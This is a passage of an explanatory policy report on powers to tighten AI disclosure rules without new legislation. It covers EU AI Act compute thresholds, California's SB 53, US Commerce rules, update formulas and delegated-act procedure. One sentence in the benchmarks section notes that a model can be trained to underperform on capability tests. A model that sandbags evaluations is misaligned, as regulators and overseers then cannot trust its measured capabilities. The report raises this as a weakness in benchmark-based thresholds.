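# Powers to tighten AI disclosure rules without a new law, and how fast they work

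## What AI disclosure rules require, and the powers to change them

AI disclosure laws require developers of large AI models to tell a government or the public what the models are, how the developer tested them and what went wrong. A disclosure regime is a set of such legal duties to notify, report or publish. Most regimes cover only models above a fixed size, which quickly becomes outdated because developers keep building larger models and getting more out of smaller ones. Some laws therefore include an amendment power, which is legal authority for a body other than the full legislature to change a threshold, definition or duty. That body can tighten the regime by covering more models or developers or by requiring more of them, or loosen it by doing the reverse, such as raising a size threshold.

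California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only the Legislature can update that threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, cannot lower it, and neither can the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, or the Department of Technology, which recommends new definitions every year. Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a year trained its largest language model with 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth below the threshold, and users find that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Officials could ask the company for incident reports, but it could refuse. The statute does encourage voluntary reports of incidents with models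 below the threshold, but only from developers that have also trained, or begun to train, a model above it, and this company has not.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, so the same model would be at nine times the threshold. The European counterpart of the California case is a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and officials there have more powers than in California. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide to place that one model under the stricter duties. It can also lower the threshold for all models, unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. Without taking either step, it can already demand some documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to providers of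 general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, including more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. But such requests can only test compliance with duties that the provider already has. For a model under 10^25, those duties cover documentation and copyright, but not the risk assessments that the officials in this example would most want to see.

### Training compute and FLOP

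Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is an addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The similar term FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip.

For a language model, two quantities largely determine the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model; the other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the developer trains it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that holds for many large models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

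C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 counts roughly two operations per parameter for each token's forward pass through the model, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The Californian model above, with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

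In a second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. In one worked example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reaches half of that in practice. At those rates, the Californian model would need 20,000 chips running for about fifteen weeks.

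Legislators like training compute as a measure largely because a run that uses 20,000 chips for fifteen weeks has to be planned. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a threshold, and the Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins. An outsider who learns which chips the company used, and for how long, can repeat the calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites both advance estimation and outside checking, along with the correlation between compute and a model's capabilities and risks, and concludes that compute is the most suitable metric at present for a first filter. It also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and proposes using a threshold to pick out models for closer examination and evaluations to inform the choice of safeguards.

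Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, as the Commission's own examples show. A model may take 10^24 FLOP to train and still only transcribe speech or only play chess. The opposite error matters more for disclosure, because nobody has to report a capable model that took little compute to train.

Reported compute is also imprecise, which matters near a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25. The total also depends on what is counted. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept ten, all 100 count. It does not have to count safety testing, failed experiments, or the training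 of a larger "parent" model from which it distils a smaller one, meaning that the smaller model learns from the parent's outputs. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and has no comparable list of exclusions. Whoever sets the counting rules can therefore change which models cross a threshold without changing the threshold itself.

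### Three disclosure regimes

The EU AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), every provider must keep technical documentation on its model's training, testing and evaluation and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission's working test is that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in it. The provider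 must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) also requires the provider to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The provider must secure the model against cyberattack as well. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Most of the information disclosed under these rules stays with officials, though the public gets the summary of training content and a list of the models in the upper tier.

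California, by contrast, leans towards publication. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to ZwillGen, a law firm, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad, adaptable, general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Their transparency reports must summarise their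 risk assessments. They must also send the Office confidential summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company, including models the public has never seen. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models. The Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about the industrial base for national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024, then proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Under the proposal, anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months, or acquiring a computing cluster capable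 of more than 10^20 operations per second, would notify the Bureau each quarter. The Bureau would then ask about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to find dangerous flaws), and the company would have 30 days to answer. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the Bureau meant to cover in a separate survey. All the information collected was confidential. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

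### Kinds of amendment power

Six kinds of power recur in these laws and in their counterparts elsewhere. The list below starts with powers to rewrite binding text for every developer and ends with powers that leave the text unchanged. The order is rough, because a strong power granted narrowly can matter less than a weaker one granted broadly.

The strongest of these powers is the delegated act, a binding measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. The Commission could use one to replace the figure 10^25 in the text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission. Under *Article 53*, it could use others to rewrite the annexes that list what a provider's documentation must contain, or to set how providers calculate what they report there. An implementing act, by contrast, sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law and cannot amend it.

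An agency rule binds developers as firmly as a statute does, but it can settle only what the statute left open. US agencies make such rules through rulemaking, in which the agency proposes a text, takes public comment and then issues the final version. Commerce's 2024 proposal is an example, and it shows that updates can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. The Bureau expected the number of companies above the thresholds to grow, and said its future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time," meaning that it might raise the thresholds.

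Some laws leave details to ministers rather than an agency, and the ministers set them by cabinet decree. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which the government can revise without a vote in the National Assembly.

Designation puts one named model or developer under a duty without changing the general rule. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, applying criteria in an annex. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. Designation is the most direct remedy for the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it does not cover the next such model. Similarly, if the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP persuades the Commission that the model does not present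 systemic risks, the extra duties end for that model alone.

Guidelines carry less weight in law than in practice. They set out how an authority reads a statute, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on its own interpretation, so a provider that ignores it would have to win in court. Guidelines can also substantially change which models the rules cover. The draft that the Commission consulted on in April set the working threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, and the final text published in July loosened it tenfold to 10^23, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records. The Commission made the change because the smaller reference models in its draft came from academic and non-profit research groups, which it considered unrepresentative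 of what the Act should cover.

The weakest power is to advise a legislature. Each year, the California Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit, and send recommendations to the Legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature may ignore them. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change these definitions by rule, a power near the top of this ranking. The final bill provided for recommendations instead, which is why the officials in the opening example can only ask for a change.

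### Reading an amendment power

The name of the instrument settles less than one might hope. Six questions bring out most of what matters in any particular grant.

1. Who holds the power? Separating it from supervision has a cost. In California the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, while a different department advises on definitions.

2. What can the holder change: a threshold, a definition, the content of reports, or the list of duties itself? Authority over one does not carry over to the others. The Commission can alter the 10^25 figure and the contents of the documentation annexes, but neither grant would let it create a wholly new reporting duty. Direction belongs under this question too. The Digital Omnibus, the EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a power that runs only towards loosening: according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the Commission may identify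 cases in which certain product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, and limit the AI Act's requirements there. It concerns regulated products and has no bearing on model thresholds.

3. Must the holder use it? Article 51 provides that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, whereas Article 53 merely empowers it to amend the documentation annexes. The stronger verb comes with a qualification, "when necessary," and the Commission is the first judge of necessity. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

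4. What sets it in motion? It may be a date, as with California's annual review. It may be an outside event such as the scientific panel's alert, or a broad condition such as "evolving technological developments." A date at least guarantees that somebody looks.

5. Who can block it? Either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three, under *Article 97* in the European Commission's edition. Either can also revoke the Commission's power altogether, at any time, though delegated acts already in force survive.

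6. When does it expire? The Commission's power over the thresholds runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews itself unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Commerce's instruction to keep its thresholds current had no end date at all. It lasted less than fifteen months, because it stood in an executive order and the next president could withdraw it with a signature.

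## Choosing a new threshold and deciding which way it should move

A body with the power to change a compute threshold still has to choose a new number, and trends in AI development give it reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind can later fall below the threshold. That is a reason to lower it. But the largest training runs also keep growing, so more models exceed the threshold every year, including many that no longer stand out, which is a reason to raise it.

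### Two update rules

Suppose officials want the threshold to go on covering models of the same capability. Let C be the old threshold, t the number of years since legislators set it, and e the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year (the letter has nothing to do with the mathematical constant). The new threshold T is then:

T = C / e^t

If officials would rather keep the threshold at the same distance from the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day, they need g, the factor by which the compute in the largest training runs grows each year:

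T = C × g^t

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Over two years, a little less than the time since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with e = 3 and g = 4.5, the capability rule would lower it to 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, and the frontier rule would raise it to 10^25 × 20.25, or about 2.0 × 10^26. The second figure is about 180 times the first. The European model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example would be at eight times the capability rule's threshold and less than a twentieth of the frontier rule's.

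The results also depend on the starting date. If we count from December 2023, when the Parliament and the Council reached final agreement on the Act, t is almost three years. At three years, the same rates give 3.7 × 10^23 and 9.1 × 10^26.

The rate g is much better known than the other rate. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With g = 5, the frontier rule gives 2.5 × 10^26 after two years, which is close to the first answer.

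### How fast training gets cheaper

Doubling e to 6 cuts the capability rule's result to 2.8 × 10^23, a quarter of the earlier figure, because the error compounds over the two years. Published estimates of e, collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, differ by much more than a factor of two. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which later researchers often take as their starting point, puts e at 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, gives 6 by its main method. The Epoch AI post's own guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyzes models from 2023 to 2025, gives 16 or 60 depending on how the results are averaged. At the low end, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*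 (2025) imply about 2.2 a year for models of around 10^23 FLOP.

| Source of the estimate | e | Capability rule's threshold after two years, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
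| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At e = 10, the threshold for the AI Act's upper tier would already have fallen to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the two tiers would merge.

Part of the disagreement comes from having little data. Researchers often pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with progressively less compute, and fit a trend line to them, sometimes with only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Carelessly extending that one-month gain over a year gives an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

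There may also be no single e, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, and would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 if the trend held. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The EU's threshold is another two orders of magnitude higher.

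A regulator's counting rules also affect e, because some of the measured gain comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Since the Commission does not count the parent's training, every improvement in distillation lets a more capable model stay below the threshold. Counting that training would make e smaller.

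None of this looks close to settled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. It found that, of the model's inputs, existing estimates disagreed most on the rate of efficiency progress, where they differed by an order of magnitude. An authority relying on the capability rule could currently defend almost any threshold between 10^21 and 10^24.

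### The Joint Research Centre's study

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a detailed study of the problem by outside experts. The Commission does not answer for their conclusions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour the frontier rule. (The Centre for the Governance of AI has a separate paper of the same name.) Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. This proposal touches on a wider political dispute.

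Erben and colleagues start from three reasons to move the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Society's adaptation is a reason to raise it, because a model may become less dangerous once people have built defences against it. Limited staff are another reason to raise it, since an authority can examine only so many models properly, and Erben and colleagues give this a great deal of weight. Lowering the threshold to follow efficiency would bring in many older models that nobody worries about, so they treat it as a last resort. They rely on designation to cover small but dangerous models.

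This division of labour makes sense in the EU, but it would work badly in California, which has no power of designation. Raising the threshold there would simply release models from their duties. Even in the EU, the AI Office has to find a small model before designating it, and the model's provider has no duty to notify anyone.

The study has two versions of the review procedure. Its summary suggests that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The authority would consider how many models the current threshold captures, how much more capable recent models have become, and what evidence there is of more efficient algorithms. Because the new threshold has to last until the next review, the authority would also have to allow for growth in the meantime. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs roughly double in six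 months.

In their fourth section, Erben and colleagues compare scheduled reviews with two alternatives: a formula that ties the threshold to the largest known training run, and a standing expert body that watches developments continuously and changes the threshold when it sees reason to. They tentatively prefer the standing body, because permanent staff would build expertise and could respond to a sudden breakthrough. However, this would create uncertainty for developers, since a model might come under new duties while it was still being developed. They suggest some protections, including a minimum period between changes and published, non-binding forecasts of future thresholds. Training runs typically take two to six months, so a forecast that covers the next review would be long enough for many of them.

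The authority would also adjust the threshold based on its own findings. If it kept finding little risk in the models it examined above the threshold, it would raise the number. Companies could exploit any of these arrangements, for instance by timing an announcement about a large training run to move the threshold. The authors acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

Two of Erben and colleagues' factual premises look weaker than they did in 2025. The first is that training compute was growing faster than efficiency. They flagged the uncertainty at the time, and if the best guess in Epoch AI's post is right, efficiency growth (e) is now 10 and compute growth (g) is 5. The second is that there was no sign of what they regard as the worst case for compute thresholds, in which developers stop enlarging their base models and improve them through additional training that uses little compute.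 Epoch AI has since observed that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That is only one observation, and better data could explain it, but a review would have to consider evidence of this kind.

### What counts towards the total, and what counts as one model

Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second kind should count. Searching for each move, which produced the training material, took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from the move took about 10^11, so a rule that covered only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

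Similar questions arise with post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after its main training run. Post-training used to take a small share of the compute. By the study's estimate, one common form of it, supervised fine-tuning, added about 1% to the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Under the study's proposal, providers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them. The figure is 20% because estimates of training compute are uncertain by about that much.

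The exemption reduces paperwork, but capability does not rise in proportion to compute. In one case the study cites, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training worth about 2% of the original compute. The authority could use its right to ask in such a case only if somebody had noticed the improvement. Although a model that thinks for longer can do more, the study also excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer users, on the grounds that this happens after the developer has handed the model over.

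Deciding where one model ends and another begins is just as difficult. When a developer merges two models that grew from a common base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each. They would not add models together when a system only passes each question to whichever model suits it best. If a developer built ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a larger one, they would count only the largest component, so the result would be at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, not above it, even though the parts took 10^26 FLOP to train. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and would revisit it if that happened. Some developers may also move to continuous training, where a model never has a final run. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a provider should notify the authority when it commits to a training plan that will cross the threshold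 within a set period.

### How many models are above the line

Outsiders can only estimate how many models any of these thresholds would cover. Epoch AI has named 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

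In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the numbers to 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, set aside a share for training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Models above 10^25, total by year's end | Models above 10^26, total by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
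|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The paper tested its method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted interval. This test offers limited support because the method was fitted to data from those same years. The forecasts also cover models worldwide, including some that will never reach the EU market.

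Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast for the higher threshold, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement adds only a little confidence. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, so an authority that counted every such variant separately would have more models to supervise.

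By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, as proposed, would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, still slightly more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind. By the end of 2028 the count would be 81, more than the 77 above 10^25 two years earlier. A single tenfold increase therefore delays the growth in covered models by about two years.

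### Absolute and relative thresholds

An authority that wants a steady workload could define the threshold relative to the frontier, so that it adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a version with a three-month cycle. At the start of each period the regulator identifies the largest existing model, and the duties apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute. The last column of the table shows that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models every year. The other columns show running totals, which exaggerates the contrast, but the number of new models above 10^25 also rises, from roughly 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

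The text of the AI Act somewhat supports this approach. The threshold exists to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models do.

For a developer, though, a relative threshold is harder to plan around, because a competitor can move it suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have jumped ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate reach that level. GPT-4 does not, so Grok-3's release would have put it below the threshold without making it any safer.

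Erben and colleagues suggest a steadier version, which ties the threshold to the overall growth trend instead of the single largest run. Developers could then calculate it years ahead. But a rule that assumes fivefold annual growth would set the threshold too high if growth slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to the same pace, a threshold that began at a fifth of the largest run would exceed the compute used to train any existing model in a little over two years. Someone would still have to review the formula, whatever legal form the indexing took.

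The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on where the risk comes from. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, its rank among other models doesn't matter, and an absolute threshold that falls over time works better. A relative threshold works better, and costs less to run, if officials mostly want to see unexamined capabilities early.

### Alternatives to compute

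Training cost is the closest substitute for training compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million. Developers budget for training in advance, so a cost threshold is nearly as predictable as one in FLOP. Cost is harder to check than compute, because nobody has settled whether salaries and failed experiments belong in the total. A fixed dollar limit would also allow more compute over time. Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the same budget would buy about 2.2 times as much compute after two years.

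A company's revenue is easier to check than any property of its models. Auditors already examine it, and a company usually knows well ahead whether it will cross a limit. A rule based on revenue alone would have covered the Californian company with sales of $2 billion and a model just under 10^26 operations. It would also have covered retailers and banks with modest models, and missed a new laboratory with billions from investors and no customers. SB 53 avoids covering the retailers and banks by using revenue only to add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A threshold based on research and development spending would cover the new laboratory, but companies have some freedom in what they book as research. Neither revenue nor research spending identifies which model officials should examine.

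A threshold based on the number of users would address a different danger. In a separate study for the Joint Research Centre, a team led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argued that even an unremarkable model can do systemic harm if millions of people rely on it, for example by spreading misinformation. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes their scheme, in which providers with more than a few thousand users would report monthly user numbers to the AI Office. Most companies already track these figures. But a provider cannot know before release how popular its model will be, and the authority would largely depend on the provider's own count. The provider may have no count at all for a model that anyone can download and run. User numbers also would not reveal a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use, one of the situations SB 53 addresses.

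Benchmarks, or standardised tests of capability, would let officials hold capability constant without estimating e. They would make the threshold much less predictable, since a developer learns its model's score only after training and could not notify anyone beforehand. Scores are also hard to check. An official with access to the model can repeat a test, but scores change with the wording of the questions, and a developer can train a model to underperform or submit a different version from the one it sells. Models also reach the top of popular benchmarks within a few years, after which the authority would need new tests as well as a new threshold. Erben and colleagues think a varied set of benchmarks, with standard prompts and fixed rules on which version to test and when, would reduce some of these problems, and suggest that regulators consider combining it with training compute.

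## Amending the EU thresholds and annexes by delegated act

The European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold since 1 August 2024 but has not yet done so. Three other powers in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models let it change the criteria for designating individual models, set measurement methods and change what providers must document. All four powers use the same delegated-act procedure, so adding one line to an annex takes the same steps as changing the threshold.

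### What the Commission can change

In the European Commission's edition, Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" of the article. Paragraph 2 contains the 10^25 figure, but paragraph 1 contains only the condition that a model have "high impact capabilities", so it is unclear what the Commission could amend there. On a broad reading, it could rewrite the test for the upper tier, but that would probably exceed what EU law lets a legislature delegate.

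The article gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while increased hardware efficiency is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford a large training run. The wording therefore allows the Commission to tighten or loosen the rules.

The Commission may also "supplement benchmarks and indicators", which could matter more than its power to change the compute threshold. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and a model below that threshold also belongs in the upper tier if evaluations show that it has them. But Article 51 doesn't specify any tests or passing scores, so a provider can't reliably tell whether its model qualifies. If a delegated act set them, the European model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might then enter the upper tier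 on its test results, even with the threshold still at 10^25.

A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies* proposes a way for officials to compare a new model's capability with that of the most advanced models. It combines models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many correlated measurements into a few. The resulting composite score should be harder to distort than a score on a single test.

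Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update Annex XIII, the list of criteria it applies when it designates a single model. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute and the number of registered end-users, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a 2025 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under a threshold in the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. An amendment would not by itself put any model under a duty, since the Commission would still have to designate the model, but it would change which designations the Commission could defend in court.

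Under Article 53(5), the Commission can set methods for measuring and calculating the figures in providers' technical documentation, particularly training compute and energy consumption, so that officials can compare and verify them. The rules for counting compute are now only in guidelines, and a delegated act would make a counting method binding for the documentation. It is less certain that the same method would decide which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, because Article 53(5) covers only the documentation. It would be odd, though, for a provider to report one total in its documentation and rely on another to stay below the threshold.

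Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". Annex XI lists what a provider must record for the AI Office. One part applies to every provider and another only to providers of models with systemic risk. Annex XII lists what a provider must tell companies that build products on its model. The Commission can add or delete items in either annex.

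### What only the legislature can change

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of any EU law, and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The legislature must settle the essential elements itself. This rule is older than the present treaty. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, cites a line of judgments beginning with *Germany v Commission* for the principle that only the legislature can adopt rules essential to the subject matter.

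The treaty does not define "essential". In a 2012 case about surveillance at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests. It also held that the question depends on objective factors a court can review, so the legislature cannot make something non-essential just by calling it a detail. Under a 2016 judgment on Article 290, a power to amend allows the Commission to change the text of a law, while a power to supplement only allows it to fill in what the text leaves open. No court has yet applied these tests to the compute threshold, because the Commission has not changed it.

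The Commission could lower the threshold to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in the European model trained with 9 × 10^24. The legislature expressly gave it this power, so the change would be about as legally safe as a delegated act can be. The new threshold would still have to serve the stated purpose, "to reflect the state of the art". Because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, the Commission would need evidence that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can match today's leading models, not just those of 2023. The article therefore fits the frontier rule better than the capability rule.

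The purpose of the rules also limits how far the Commission can raise the threshold. It could easily defend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since dozens of models will soon exceed it. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP would leave the upper tier empty. That would amount to repealing the tier, which only the legislature can do.

Even a valid amendment might not bind every model at once. Mohrs and Zenner (2024) report in *The AI Act*, an overview of the law's timetable, that general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A threshold lowered before the 2027 deadline would affect newer models first.

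After reports that a model is good at breaking into computer systems, the Commission might add a line to Annex XI requiring every provider to record the results of any tests of that ability. Article 53(6) appears to allow this. The requirement would apply even to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, without any change to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Office could then ask for the documentation.

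The annex can only require providers to document what they have done, so a provider that had run no adversarial tests could truthfully record that it had run none. The duty to run such tests is in Article 55 and applies only to the upper tier. A delegated act that used an annex to impose them on every provider would erase the distinction between the tiers. A new item in the annex would also miss open-source models below the upper tier, which are exempt from this documentation, and the public would not see what providers wrote.

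The Commission could not use a delegated act to add a duty to report planned training runs, such as the one the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The existing duty to notify is in Article 52(1). In the European Commission's edition of Article 97, the list of delegated powers includes only one paragraph of Article 52, the fourth, on designation criteria.

The Commission could use other means to get earlier notice of some models. The existing two-week notice for upper-tier models can already fall due before training starts, since the two weeks run from when the provider learns that a model will qualify. Erben and colleagues propose starting this period when the provider commits resources to pre-training, and say that providers need more clarity about how certain they must be that a model will exceed the threshold. The Commission could give that clarity in guidelines. Lowering the threshold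 would then extend the early notice to smaller models.

A delegated act could not require regular reports on future training runs, or cover models that a company never intends to place on the EU market. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, from September 2026, the competition lawyer Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act's scope. If that is right, a company could train a dangerous model for its own use without any of these duties applying. Changing that would mean changing which activities the law covers, which seems clearly to be an essential element that a delegated act cannot alter.

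### The procedure in Article 97

The Commission first drafts the act and consults experts designated by each member state, as Article 97(4) requires. The experts advise but do not vote. In this respect a delegated act is easier to adopt than an implementing act, for which a committee of member states usually votes on the draft.

Next, the Commission normally publishes the draft delegated act on its website for four weeks and accepts comments from anyone, though Article 97 does not mention this step. It then revises the draft, has it translated into the EU's official languages and adopts it. The adopted act is not yet binding.

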